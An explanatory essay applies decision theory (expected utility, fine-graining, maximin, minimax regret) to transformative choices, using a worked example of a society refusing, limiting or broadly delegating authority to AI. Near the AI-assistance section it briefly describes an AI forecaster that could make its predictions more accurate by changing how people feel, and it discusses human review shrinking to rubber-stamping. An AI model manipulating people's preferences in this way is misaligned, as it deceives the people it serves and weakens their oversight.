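# Precautionary and maximin decision rules for choices that change the chooser's values

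## What makes a choice that changes your values hard to evaluate?

Precautionary and maximin rules are meant for choices where the chooser knows too little to work out what each option is worth on average. Maximin picks the option whose worst outcome is best. Precautionary principles are a looser family of rules that put avoiding catastrophe ahead of gaining benefits when knowledge is poor. To use any of these rules, you have to know which outcomes are bad. For most choices you can, because your judgment of the outcome stays the same. For example, you would judge a flood to be bad both before and after the dam breaks.

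Having a first child or converting to a religion can change what a person cares about, so they may judge the result by different values from the ones they used to make the choice. Philosophers call a choice *transformative* if it changes what the chooser values and the chooser cannot know beforehand what its result will be like to live with. A similar problem arises when a society decides how much authority to give AI systems, since people who have lived for decades with AI making many of their decisions may not want what people want now. A rule to avoid the worst outcome gives little guidance until someone decides whose values determine which outcome is worst.

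### Expected utility

The default theory of rational choice, and the prevailing one according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), is expected utility theory. It has four ingredients. The chooser has some *options*. There are several *states* the world might be in, and the chooser does not know which is the real one. An option and a state together fix an outcome, and the chooser gives each outcome a *utility*, a number for how good it is. Finally the chooser has a *credence* in each state, a degree of belief written as a probability between 0 and 1. The expected utility of an option A is the sum of its utilities across the states, each weighted by the credence in that state:

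$$EU(A) = p(S_1)\,u(A,S_1) + p(S_2)\,u(A,S_2) + \dots$$

The rational choice, on this theory, is the option with the highest total.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives the example of a $100 bet on a football team that has a 50% chance of winning. You gain $105 if the team wins and lose $100 if it doesn't. If each dollar counts as one unit of utility, the bet's expected utility is 0.5 × 105 + 0.5 × (−100) = 2.5. Not betting has an expected utility of 0, so you should bet.

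The bettor is uncertain only about who will win. They know what $105 is worth to them and expect it to be worth about the same after the game. Credences represent the uncertainty about the world, and the utilities enter the sum as known values. A transformative choice is harder to evaluate because the chooser can't take the utilities as given.

### Becoming a parent

In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, the philosopher L. A. Paul (2015) uses the decision to have a first child to illustrate the problem. Paul argues that nobody can rationally follow the usual advice, which is to imagine life as a parent and life without children, then pick whichever looks better.

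The argument starts from a thought experiment by Frank Jackson. Mary is a scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room, where she has learned every scientific fact about colour. When she walks out and sees something red, she still learns what seeing red is like. Paul adds that, before she leaves, Mary also doesn't know which emotions and desires the sight of red will set off in her, or what having those emotions while seeing red will feel like. Red might delight her or terrify her, so she cannot put a value on leaving the room.

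Paul says that a person without children is in Mary's position, because nothing in that person's past, including time with other people's children, is enough like carrying, meeting and raising a child of one's own. Paul calls an experience *epistemically transformative* when you can learn what it is like only by having it. If the decision depends on what parenthood will be like, the person cannot assign a utility to that outcome and so cannot calculate the expected utility of choosing it.

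Paul's version of the theory allows rough estimates and honest mistakes, but she argues that a prospective parent cannot estimate the value of having a child with any accuracy at all. A guess could be right only by luck. People can predict some things, such as the cost or the lost sleep, but the unknown part could be good or bad enough to outweigh them. Someone who stays childless because of what they imagine parenthood would have been like is also guessing.

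Many philosophers think this overstates our ignorance about new experiences. For example, Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015) reply in *Expecting the Unexpected* that a new experience often resembles familiar ones enough for us to assign credences about how desirable it would be.

Paul's other kind of transformation creates a different difficulty. An experience is *personally transformative* when it radically changes what it is like to be you, perhaps by replacing your core preferences. A new parent may care less about a career or a pet, or put the child's welfare above their own. In a footnote, Paul describes the case that matters most for what follows. Having a child would be a bad outcome by the preferences a woman has before the birth, but having the child changes her preferences so that it is a good outcome by her new ones. Paul says there is sociological evidence that this happens.

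One kind of transformation can happen largely without the other. Tasting durian, a pungent Southeast Asian fruit, teaches you something that no description could, but it leaves your life much as it was. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells a story of Derek Parfit's that is nearly the reverse. A young Russian socialist stands to inherit a fortune and sees that wealth may cost him his ideals. He has a fair idea of what a rich man's life is like, but the rich man he may become would approve of things he now despises. He tells his wife to regard that later man as someone else.

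Better information could in principle cure the first problem. Paul concedes that if a perfect duplicate of you had a child and reported back on how to value the outcome, you could put the numbers into an ordinary decision rule. But those numbers would reflect a parent's preferences. Paul makes much the same point in *Becoming a Vampire*, the opening chapter of her book on the subject, where all your friends have become vampires and warmly recommend it. Their testimony is suspect because they now have the preferences of vampires. Villiger (2024) writes in *Transformative Experience*, a survey of the debate, that the chooser has to decide whether to use past, present or transformed preferences, while probably not knowing what the transformed ones will be. Expected utility theory uses one utility function and provides no rule for choosing among several that you might hold at different times.

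### Deep uncertainty about values

Policy analysts arrived at a neighbouring problem from a different direction. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a RAND study of how to plan decades ahead, borrowed the phrase "deep uncertainty" from a talk by the economist Kenneth Arrow on climate policy and gave it their own definition. Uncertainty counts as deep, in their sense, when the analysts cannot say, or the people who have to decide together dispute, at least one of these things:

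1. which models describe how the parts of the system affect one another;
2. which probabilities to put on the key variables in those models;
3. how to value the possible outcomes.

Most discussion of uncertainty concerns the first two items. In 1921, the economist Frank Knight distinguished measurable risk from unmeasurable uncertainty. Transformative choice belongs under the third item. The chooser may understand what will happen and still not know how to evaluate it, because the values they will hold afterwards are not yet settled.

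But a choice that changes your values is an unusual case of the third item in the definition. When Lempert and colleagues applied the definition to global sustainable development, the disagreement about values was mainly among people alive at the same time. They scored each imagined future on four measures of human progress, which weighted wealth and the environment differently. They also tested a "values surprise", in which people from 2030 onwards live in virtual worlds of their own making and care about nothing that we or our ancestors would recognise. This did little harm to the performance of the environmental policy that Lempert and colleagues favoured.

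That result is less reassuring than it sounds. The analysts still judged the policy's performance by today's values, so the surprise changed how future people behaved but not the standard for judging the policy. Their model also treated the preferences of future decision-makers as unknown and beyond the influence of present policy. They saw this as a shortcoming, and suggested that actions which shape how values evolve may be among the most important ones open to policymakers. Neither simplification works for a transformative choice, because the choice helps bring about the new values and the chooser must also decide whether to keep judging by today's. The parties who cannot agree are now the same person or society at different times, and only the earlier one gets to choose.

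The chooser may also have no good basis for a credence about how their values would change. Prospective parents can at least look at surveys of people who have had children, but a society considering giving AI systems wide authority has no earlier societies to learn from.

### What delegation means here

In *The social consequences of AI delegation*, Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) say that a person delegates when they adopt an AI system's recommendation or framing in a decision that matters, with little independent checking or with less thought than they would otherwise have given it. Asking a chatbot for background information need not count as delegation, but acting on its answer may. Here the question is also who holds authority, and there are three options. *Refusing* means that people keep making the decisions. *Limited delegation* means giving AI systems authority over a bounded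 range of decisions, under human review. *Broad delegation* means giving them wide authority over decisions that is hard to take back.

If a hospital network refuses to delegate decisions to AI, its staff decide on treatment and budgets, perhaps after consulting software. Under limited delegation, an AI system books operating theatres and handles routine repeat prescriptions, and staff check its work and can overturn it. Under broad delegation, AI systems set treatment priorities, divide up the budget and decide whom to hire. Ten years later, the managers who used to do this have retired and no one has trained replacements. The network could still cancel the contract, but it would have trouble running itself immediately afterward.

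Limited delegation depends on human reviewers having the time, information and incentives to contest the machine's output. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno warn that in busy or high-pressure settings, the reviewer's job can shrink to approving whatever the machine proposes. Delegation that was meant to be limited then starts to become broad.

Living under broad delegation to AI systems could change what people value, partly because these systems carry preferences about what counts as a good outcome, which come from training and from the decisions of the companies that build them. People who take the output for neutral information can absorb those preferences without noticing. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno also describe a loop in which developers train models on human behaviour, the models influence how people behave, and developers train the next models on the result. Filtering machine-written text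 out of the training data would not break this loop, because people's own behaviour would already have changed. People who rarely have to weigh up hard decisions might also lose the ability to do so, or stop minding that they no longer do. Evidence on all this is still thin, though *Deflecting the Value Compass*, a 2026 study of conversations with language models, finds a temporary shift in people's priorities toward personal concerns.

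People may also slide into such a change without ever deciding on it. In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) uses the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit's distinction between opting for a life-changing step, which means facing it as one's own decision, and drifting into it through inertia or circumstance. Ji worries that an AI system that ranks someone's options can make drifting feel like opting, because it also shapes which futures look desirable and within reach. Whole societies could drift too. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes how incremental AI development could erode human influence over a society's main systems until human values no longer guide them. Treating broad delegation as one choice made at one moment is therefore a simplification, but a useful one for comparing decision rules.

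It is still unclear whether the new values would be worse. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno point out that AI advice can widen access to expertise and show people alternatives they would never have considered, so people might welcome some of the change on reflection. A chooser who takes both possibilities seriously has to consider more than one set of later values.

### The running example

A *valuation* is a utility function that the chooser might come to hold. Suppose there are only two. Someone who comes to hold valuation G values the benefits of delegation, such as better health and more free time, and doesn't much mind who made the decisions. Someone who comes to hold valuation B cares a great deal about people governing their own affairs, and under broad delegation finds that they have lost this control and that it is very hard to get back. The three options score as follows.

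| Option | If you come to hold valuation G | If you come to hold valuation B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing | 40 | 40 |
| Limited delegation | 70 | 30 |
| Broad delegation | 100 | 0 |

Each column of the table scores all three options by a single valuation. For example, the 40 at the top of the G column is the value of refusing according to valuation G. Broad delegation ranks first under G, followed by limited delegation and then refusing, and the order is reversed under B.

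The numbers are invented to illustrate the decision rules and are not estimates of what delegating to AI would bring. Zero is the bottom of this scale and does not represent extinction or a life without value. Refusing scores 40 in both columns to keep the arithmetic simple, though values may still change in a society that refuses.

Both columns of the table use one scale, so a ten-point gap under G counts for as much as a ten-point gap under B. This assumption is contestable. The table also contains no credences. How likely the chooser is to end up with G or with B, and whether the option chosen makes one of them likelier, are separate questions, and the chooser may have no good answer to either.

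Paul would first object that nobody facing the real decision could fill in the six cells. Maximin and the other textbook rules for choosing without probabilities still need a value for every outcome, and she argues that in a transformative choice the chooser cannot rationally supply even approximate ones. The example assumes the chooser has all six values, which leaves only the question of how to choose when the two columns conflict.

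## Can expected value deal with not knowing what you will come to value?

Textbook uses of expected utility theory deal with uncertainty about the outside world, such as tomorrow's weather, but the formula also allows uncertainty about the chooser's own values. In *Transformative experience and decision theory*, Richard Pettigrew (2015) proposes that people facing a transformative choice treat their future utility function as another unknown fact. They would assign a credence to each utility function they might have, then maximise expected utility as usual. Pettigrew later called this the *fine-graining* reply to Paul, because it divides each state of the world into several finer ones.

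### How the fine-graining reply works

Pettigrew (2017), in *Transformative experience and the knowledge norms for action*, considers someone deciding whether to apply to adopt a child. The usual set-up has two states: the application succeeds or it fails. The person needs a utility for succeeding but, if Paul is right, can't determine it before becoming a parent. Fine-graining the states avoids this problem as follows.

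1. List the utilities that the person might assign to being a parent. Pettigrew uses −12, 3 and 10.
2. Split the state "the application succeeds" into three, one for each number. In one of them, for example, the application succeeds and being a parent is worth 3.
3. Fill in the utilities. This is now trivial, since each state already specifies its own.
4. Put a credence on each of the new states, supposing that the person applies.
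5. Multiply, add up, and compare the total with the value of not applying.

Pettigrew imagines that 30% of parents put the value of parenthood at −12, 60% at 3 and 10% at 10. The applicant uses these proportions as credences and is sure the application will succeed. Applying then has an expected utility of 0.3 × (−12) + 0.6 × 3 + 0.1 × 10 = −0.8. If staying childless counts as 0, the person should not apply, even though 70% of these parents value being parents, because the strong regret of the minority outweighs the milder satisfaction of most of the others.

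In general, if $u_1, u_2, \dots$ are the utility functions you might have, the expected utility of an option A is

$$EU(A)=\sum_{S}\sum_{i} p_A(S,u_i)\,u_i(A,S)$$

where $p_A(S,u_i)$ is your credence that, if you chose A, the world would be in state S and your utility function would be $u_i$. You never have to know what the new experience is like. You only need a list of how much you might value it, and a credence for each entry.

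Some decision theorists see no obstacle here, because they think a choice is rational if it maximises expected utility, whatever the chooser was thinking. In Pettigrew's example, a person takes an umbrella only because they always dress as much like Mary Poppins as they can. They have still chosen rationally if taking it maximises their expected utility. But Paul's challenge is aimed at people who want to use the theory to deliberate. This includes a government considering broad delegation, because it has to give its reasons before it acts.

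### The thresholds in the running example

Let p be the credence that you will come to hold valuation G, so that the credence in B is 1 − p. The three options are then worth:

- refusing: 40p + 40(1 − p) = 40
- limited delegation: 70p + 30(1 − p) = 30 + 40p
- broad delegation: 100p + 0(1 − p) = 100p

Limited delegation has a higher expected value than refusing when 30 + 40p > 40, or p > 0.25. Broad delegation has a higher expected value than limited delegation when 100p > 30 + 40p, or p > 0.5.

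| Credence in G (p) | Refusing | Limited delegation | Broad delegation | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 40 | 34 | 10 | Refusing |
| 0.25 | 40 | 40 | 25 | Refusing and limited tie |
| 0.4 | 40 | 46 | 40 | Limited |
| 0.5 | 40 | 50 | 50 | Limited and broad tie |
| 0.6 | 40 | 54 | 60 | Broad |

Limited delegation is never the best option once you know which valuation you hold, but it has the highest expected value for middle values of p because it does tolerably well under both valuations. At p = 0.6, broad delegation has the highest expected value despite a 40% chance of the worst result in the example. Expected value gives that result no extra weight for being the worst.

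Using one p for all three options is a simplification, because Pettigrew's credences are conditional on the option. Limited and broad delegation should each have their own, $p_L$ and $p_B$. Broad delegation then beats limited delegation when $p_B$ is greater than 0.3 + 0.4$p_L$. Suppose people have a 0.3 chance of holding G under limited delegation, but years of living with AI-made decisions under broad delegation raise it to 0.8. Limited delegation is then worth 42 and broad delegation 80. The margin is wide largely because broad delegation makes people more likely to approve of it.

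Fine-graining does not settle whether approval of that sort should count. For values that change, Pettigrew proposes basing the choice on a weighted sum of the utilities a person assigns at different times of life. In *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, he describes himself as a collective of selves with different values. The running example gives all the weight to the later selves.

### Where the probability could come from

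Paul accepts that a chooser can expand the list of states and form credences in them, but she has doubts about the evidence for those credences. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa think there is plenty of evidence, because you can know how much you would value an experience without knowing what it is like. For example, almost everyone can tell that they would hate a year of solitary confinement, though few people know what it is like.

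The simplest evidence is testimony. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa imagine that Mary, the scientist in the black-and-white room, reads about a funfair attraction called the Mystery Closet. Thousands of customers have gone in, and all say they greatly valued the experience. Mary has no idea what happens inside, but she has good reason to go in. If half the people who try durian like it and half find it slightly nauseating, her credence that she will like it should be 0.5.

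Behaviour is also evidence of how good an experience is. Nobody knows what it is like to be a dog, but anyone watching one race around a beach can see that it is having a good time. People can also reason from similar experiences. Someone who has disliked every very salty food they have tried will probably dislike Vegemite, and a kindergarten teacher who loves looking after children has some basis for predicting how they would find parenthood.

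They also argue that Paul's standard would rule out far too much. Accepting a first date has some small chance of leading to parenthood. If a single outcome without a utility makes expected value impossible to calculate, then nobody can rationally accept a date either.

Even the testimony of Paul's vampires is useful for estimating p, which is only your credence that you will come to hold the new valuation. Your friends all came to hold it, which is strong evidence that you will too.

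There is less evidence on delegation. Researchers could ask staff at the hospital network how they feel about AI scheduling and check whether they take decisions back when they can. But that would be evidence about limited delegation, and applying it to broad delegation assumes that the two are alike. They differ in how hard it is to regain control, which is the difference that matters most to someone who holds B.

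Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa concede that real evidence is often sparse or messy. In a more realistic version of the durian case, a guidebook says that many people consider the fruit a delicacy and a minority find it disgusting, a pen pal calls it the king of fruits, and Mary's guards don't think it is a big deal. It is hard to turn this evidence into a number. They mention the view that a range of credences may fit such cases better than a single one, and add that the difficulty is not specific to transformative choices, since it arises equally when a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and more toothpaste out of a bag and asks you to predict the next object.

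Sarah Moss has a stricter objection, which Pettigrew sets out and rejects. She holds that credences can guide important decisions only if they amount to knowledge. About 0.7% of living people will die in the next year, but you don't know from this that a particular 35-year-old man has a 0.7% chance of dying, since death rates differ by age and sex. On her view, a survey of parents doesn't give a prospective parent knowledge either, because each one also belongs to many smaller groups in which the answers might be different.

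Pettigrew replies that you can average over the other groups instead of ruling them out. Suppose a survey finds that 60% of people who have lived with delegation hold G. You suspect that people who care about politics as much as you do are different, and you think it equally likely that the figure for them is 60% or 30%. Your p should then be 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.45, and the best option changes from broad to limited delegation. He also points out that Moss's standard would count against a doctor who relies on a trial in which the treatment cured 98% of patients. Pettigrew's reply seems right when you have some evidence about how the groups differ, but without any, the average is only as reliable as your guess about them.

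### Would the choice still be your own?

Paul's main reply would hold even if p were accurate. In *Reply to Symposiasts* (2019), she writes that transformative experiences leave us "without an internal guide", because we cannot look within ourselves to forecast how we will respond. When you choose between chocolate and strawberry ice cream, you remember both and imagine eating each. When you choose whether to become a parent, you have to rely on what other people say. Paul argues that choosing this way alienates you from your own decision, and warns of a future determined by "Big Data or Big Morality".

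Paul describes two decisions that she finds bizarre. Sally has always thought that a child would make her happy, but decides against having one because the data imply that she would be better off without. Anne has always expected to be miserable as a parent, but has a child because the data imply the opposite. According to Villiger's 2024 survey of the debate, Paul would object even if someone miraculously knew exactly how much they would value the outcome, because the choice would not be authentic unless they had worked this out by imagining the experience.

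Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa don't find Anne bizarre, because she changed her mind about what would satisfy her in response to new evidence. They think Paul confuses two senses in which a decision can be first-personal. You can imagine the experience from the inside, or you can aim to satisfy your own desires. Authenticity plausibly requires the second, and other people's testimony can help you do that.

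Pettigrew makes a similar point with a survey in which 70% of parents assign a high utility to parenthood and 30% a low one. You might set your credence that you would assign it a high utility at 0.7. But you would abandon that figure if you learned that the respondents' values differed drastically from yours in every other part of life. Someone merely deferring to the majority would have no reason to abandon it, so you must have been using the survey to learn about yourself.

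That answers the charge of conformism, but it doesn't fully answer Paul's worry. The abstract of Randell's doctoral thesis, *Making transformative decisions* (2024), describes the problem as one of knowing your own desires. On this account, evidence from other people can help you recognise what is desirable, but it cannot settle what you desire. You could accept a well-supported forecast that you will come to hold G and still not know whether you want to hold it.

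Imagination may also be a worse guide than Paul's contrast with ice cream suggests. *Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting* (Mathony and Messerli, 2022) pools studies that compare how happy people expect to be after an event with how happy others say they are afterwards. The events in such studies range from a football game to a positive HIV test. People tend to overestimate the effect on their happiness, and Mathony and Messerli found that they did no worse with transformative events than with ordinary ones. This is some evidence against the idea that transformation makes forecasts fail, but it doesn't show that forecasts are reliable. Happiness is also a rough substitute for what Paul has in mind, since she thinks an experience can be valuable for what it reveals even if it makes you less happy.

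Paul's own solution, which builds on that last idea, is to ask whether you want to discover what the new life is like, good or bad. Critics reply that if the unknown part of an experience can outweigh everything you know about it, it can also outweigh the value of discovery. Her solution also gives little help when several options would transform you, as limited and broad delegation both might.

Paul's objection has less force against public decisions, because she is interested in choices that people make about their own lives. A minister deciding for millions of people ought to consult surveys rather than imagine life under AI administration and go with the feeling. Citizens might still complain that someone else had chosen what they would come to value, but that complaint is about who has the right to decide.

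### Can AI supply the missing values?

Villiger (2026) argues in *AI-assisted rational decision-making* that better forecasting would not solve the problem of not knowing what you will come to value, even if an unbiased AI system drew the correct conclusions from all existing data.

Villiger thinks such a system would help with many other decisions. In easy choices, where people could in principle rank the options themselves, it saves time and corrects mistakes. It might tell a diner trying shellfish for the first time that the chance of an allergic reaction is around 3%. AI can also help with what Villiger calls hard choices, where neither option is better and they aren't equally good either, because they offer different kinds of value. Someone torn between medicine and philosophy might talk it over with a chatbot, come across a reason for becoming a doctor, and commit to it. Villiger thinks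 the reason becomes the person's own when they recognise and adopt it.

He argues that transformative choices are different because the right data, on how this person would value the new outcome, do not exist. He considers a tool that bioethicists have proposed for predicting what incapacitated patients would want from population data and the patients' own emails and social media posts. Suppose a prospective parent consulted it. The tool could count how many baby videos they watch, but to predict anything from that number it would need a generalisation drawn from other people, for instance that those who watch more baby videos value parenthood more. It could instead rely on a pattern in the person's own past, such as having enjoyed the things they wrote about warmly, but none of those things was parenthood.

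A chooser who needs only a rough p can rely on data about other people. In the running example, the chooser needs to know only whether p is below 0.25, between 0.25 and 0.5, or above 0.5. If evidence from similar people puts p between 0.55 and 0.9, broad delegation is best throughout that range. Small errors near a threshold also reduce expected value only slightly. For example, choosing broad delegation when p is 0.45 gives an expected value of 45 instead of 48.

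Villiger himself says that rational choice allows for approximation. He also accepts that AI can usefully predict whether a prisoner will reoffend, and those predictions rest on other people's records. So relying on other people's data can't be enough to disqualify a forecast. The cases differ because of Paul's demand that the values behind a decision be the chooser's own, and anyone who rejects that demand can use the forecast.

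Another of his arguments concerns the utilities themselves, and a rough estimate of p does not resolve it. Utility scales have no natural zero or unit, so you can't compare another person's 100 with your own until you can match two points on their scale with two on yours. The thresholds of 0.25 and 0.5 depend on the utilities in the example. If losing control were much worse than the example assumes, broad delegation might score −60 under B instead of 0. Its expected value would then be 160p − 60, and it would beat limited delegation only above p = 0.75. At p = 0.6 it would be worth 36 and would drop from first place to last. It is probably easier to find out which valuation people come to hold than how strongly they hold it.

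For broad delegation by a whole society, we also lack data about other people. A cautious reading of the evidence from limited delegation might put p anywhere between 0.2 and 0.7. At 0.2, refusing is best, with an expected value of 40 against 38 for limited delegation. At 0.7, broad delegation is best, with 70. Limited delegation is best in between. We can't use expected value to choose among the three until we can narrow the range.

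Villiger, following the philosopher Sharadin, also warns that a system that predicts preferences can become more accurate by changing them. A film recommender, for example, can improve its predictions by learning what you like, or by showing you the same kind of film until you like it. An AI system that forecast how people would feel about delegation, and also made many of their decisions, could make its forecasts more accurate by changing how people feel.

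Even accurate forecasts would not determine how much weight to give present values against future ones. Villiger regards this as a normative question that AI cannot answer. He also considers a "digital twin", a language model trained on your personal data and then altered as if it had become a parent. He doubts that talking to it would make your future self less alien than talking to a real parent who used to be like you.

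### When risk is part of the value

All the calculations so far treat the utilities as fixed and use p only to weight them. Randell (2023), in *The Value of Risk in Transformative Experience*, argues that this misrepresents some transformative experiences, because the risk is part of what makes them valuable. A climb without danger would be a different experience and would not bring the same sense of achievement, even though no mountaineer wants to break a leg. Randell finds something similar in less dramatic choices. A new teacher at a school full of jaded colleagues risks becoming like them, and can take pride in having helped students despite that risk.

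The difficulty lies in how decision theorists measure utility. In his later work Pettigrew uses the standard method, which comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. The best outcome is set at 10 and the worst at 0. The utility of something in between is found by identifying a gamble on the best and worst outcomes that the person considers exactly as good as having that thing for certain. If the gamble gives a 75% chance of the best outcome, the thing is worth 7.5. The method thus measures the value of an outcome as if it were guaranteed, so the value it gives to reaching a summit is the value of reaching it without risk.

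An obvious fix is to redescribe the outcome as reaching the summit after a dangerous climb. Randell replies that a climber who is certain to survive has not faced the danger. The fix also gives up the standard method's assumption that a chance has value only because of the outcome it might bring.

A defender of fine-graining could say that the utilities come from other people's reports, which already reflect how those people felt about the risk. Randell answers that such utilities were not measured by the standard method, and that the defender needs to say what other method would work. Choosers who rely on other people's reports to account for the risk may also fail to prepare for it.

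In the running example, suppose that living with the risk of ending up with B has its own value, v, which may be positive or negative. Broad delegation is then worth 100p + v. Without v, it leads limited delegation by six points at p = 0.6, so limited delegation is better if v is below −6 and the other options' values stay the same. The value of v cannot be the same for every p, because there is no risk to value when p is 0 or 1.

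For broad delegation, v is more likely to be negative. Randell accepts that some risks only make an experience worse, such as the danger to a child that comes with being a parent. When risk does add value, the value comes from facing the danger and finding a way through it, and people who have handed over most of their decisions have little opportunity to do that. Randell is concerned with the value of the experience itself, not with the preference for known over unknown options that John Collins defends as rational. She also grants that some transformative experiences, such as marrying a partner of many years, may involve little risk of this kind. But she gives no way of measuring v, and at p = 0.6 a change of a few points in v is enough to change which option is best.

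## What do maximin, minimax regret and risk aversion recommend?

Some decision rules need no credences, so they still give an answer when the chooser can say only that p, the credence in coming to hold valuation G, is between 0.2 and 0.7. The best known, maximin and minimax regret, give different answers in the running example because maximin ranks options only by their worst outcomes, whereas minimax regret also depends on the gains the chooser would miss.

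### Maximin

If $u_i(A)$ is the value of option A under valuation i, maximin picks the option with the highest value of

$$\min_i u_i(A)$$

The worst outcome is worth 40 for refusing, 30 for limited delegation and 0 for broad delegation, so maximin recommends refusing. Maximin compares only these worst outcomes, so it would still recommend refusing if broad delegation scored 1,000 under G instead of 100.

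The statistician Abraham Wald introduced the maximin rule to the study of uncertainty in the 1940s. According to *The Mighty Maximin and worst-case analysis*, he adapted it from John von Neumann's game theory, treating Nature as an opponent who responds to your choice with the worst possible outcome. A real opponent might do that, but nature does not work against you, so the assumption is only a precaution.

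In return, the chooser gets a guarantee. In the running example, someone who refuses ends up with 40 whichever valuation they come to hold, and a government can promise that without defending an estimate of p. Anderson and Zachary say in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) that worst-case rules are attractive in the public sector because they avoid probabilities, and because a clear-cut procedure helps to avoid any suspicion of favouritism.

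The best-known objection to maximin is in a review by the economist John Harsanyi, *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* (1975). Harsanyi imagines that you live in New York and have two job offers, a tedious and badly paid one in the city and an excellent one in Chicago. To take the Chicago job you would have to fly there, and the plane might crash. Death is worse than a poor job, so under maximin you should stay, however safe the flight is and however much you want the Chicago job. Harsanyi adds that anyone who took the rule seriously could never cross a street or get married.

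He thinks maximin's basic problem is that it violates continuity. A bad outcome should matter less as it becomes less likely, but under maximin it can determine the choice as long as its probability is above zero. If p were 0.99 in the running example, the expected values would be 40 for refusing, 69.6 for limited delegation and 99 for broad delegation, and maximin would still recommend refusing.

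This has an odd consequence when the choice affects what you come to value. Suppose broad delegation is almost certain to make you hold G. Maximin rejects it because you might still come to hold B. If delegation were certain to make you hold G, its worst outcome would be 100 and maximin would pick it. A small increase in how reliably delegation produces approval would move it from last place to first.

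### Do Rawls's conditions hold when values change?

Harsanyi was reviewing John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*. Rawls asks which principles people would choose for their society from behind a *veil of ignorance*, without knowing their own wealth, talents or place in it. He argues that they would use maximin, and would therefore judge a society by how its worst-off members fare. He did not recommend the rule for every decision, though. He called it a rule of thumb, most plausible when a situation has three features:

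1. The chooser has no probabilities for the outcomes, or only very unreliable ones.
2. The chooser cares little, if at all, about gaining more than the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The other options could lead to outcomes that the chooser could hardly accept.

The Chicago case lacks the first two, because we have good evidence about how often planes crash and you care a great deal about having the better job. Harsanyi accepts that maximin sometimes gives reasonable advice, but says this happens only when following it yields about as much expected utility as the best alternative.

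Broad delegation by a whole society plausibly has the first feature, given how thin the evidence about its later values is.

The second feature is harder to check because it depends on what the chooser cares about, and that may change. Under B, neither kind of delegation offers any gain over the 40 that refusing guarantees. Under G, limited delegation offers 30 points more and broad delegation 60 more, and someone who holds G cares about those points. The second feature is therefore present only if you judge by B, or by present values that resemble it.

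Rawls avoided this difficulty in his own problem. Weithman (2025) explains in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance* that Harsanyi wanted the people behind the veil to imagine having each other person's utility function, and that Rawls objected. Rawls had them compare shares of *primary goods*, such as liberties, income, opportunity and the social bases of self-respect, to which they all attach the same value. A society could try scoring the three options by primary goods, which would reduce the table's two columns to one. But people who hold G and people who hold B would probably still disagree about how much extra income makes up for a loss of political control.

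The third feature depends on which option you reject. Someone who holds B might well find life under broad delegation hard to accept. Limited delegation is worth 30 at worst, compared with 40 for refusing, and if 40 is acceptable then 30 probably is too. So Rawls's conditions give some support to ruling out broad delegation, but very little to choosing refusal over limited delegation. Maximin treats the two comparisons alike, and would recommend refusing even if limited delegation scored 39.9 under B.

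### Choosing without probabilities

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein builds on Rawls's conditions in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, an article about regulators who can list the possible outcomes of a policy but cannot put probabilities on them. He thinks pure cases are rare, but that AI may be one. He sees no basis for saying whether the chance of AI producing horrific harm within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%.

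Many economists object that only someone infinitely averse to risk would use maximin. Sunstein replies that the objection assumes the chooser has probabilities. The objection works if a regulator knows that the chance of disaster is between 0.02% and 0.05%, but not if the regulator knows nothing about the chance.

Sunstein has more sympathy with the complaint that Rawls's conditions make maximin trivial. People should obviously pay a dollar to remove a possible catastrophe, but in real disputes the precaution is expensive. Eliminating the worst cases associated with AI would also mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. He imagines a society facing many possible catastrophes of unknown probability, along with other dangers that are very bad and up to 90% likely. If it follows maximin, it may spend everything on the catastrophes and have nothing left for the other dangers.

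Sunstein's alternative is to ask how much worse one worst case is than the other, and how much you give up by avoiding the worse one. Suppose one option could bring 10 or −5 and another could bring 15 or −6. Maximin picks the first. Sunstein would too if the difference between −5 and −6 were a matter of life and death, but he would see no need to if that difference hardly mattered and 15 were much better than 10.

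In the running example, choosing refusal over broad delegation improves the worst case by 40 points but gives up as much as 60. Choosing refusal over limited delegation improves the worst case by only 10 points and gives up as much as 30. By Sunstein's test, maximin is harder to justify in the second comparison.

Sunstein's test needs some measure of how much better or worse the outcomes are, and he says it won't work without one. This limits its use for transformative choices. His regulators may know roughly how bad a pandemic would be without knowing how likely it is, but someone whose values may change is also unsure how to measure the harm. Refusing saves 10 points as measured by B and gives up 30 points as measured by G.

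He also mentions experiments in which most people, asked how to distribute goods, wanted the highest average as long as nobody fell below a decent minimum. A cautious chooser could do something similar by ruling out any option that might score below 20, then choosing the remaining option with the highest expected value. That would exclude broad delegation and make limited delegation the best option whenever p is above 0.25. The result depends on the minimum chosen, since a minimum of 35 would also exclude limited delegation.

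Sunstein concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable when the probability of a catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent. AI is one of his examples. He does not claim that rationality requires maximin.

### Minimax regret

Minimax regret counts what a cautious choice gives up. The *regret* of an option under a valuation is how far it falls short of the best option available under that valuation:

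$$R_i(A)=\max_{A'}u_i(A')-u_i(A)$$

The rule picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. Under G the best available score is 100, and under B it is 40.

| Option | Regret under G | Regret under B | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Limited delegation | 30 | 10 | 30 |
| Broad delegation | 0 | 40 | 40 |

Minimax regret therefore picks limited delegation, though not because it is the middle option. If limited delegation scored 55 under G instead of 70, its largest regret would be 45, and the rule would pick broad delegation.

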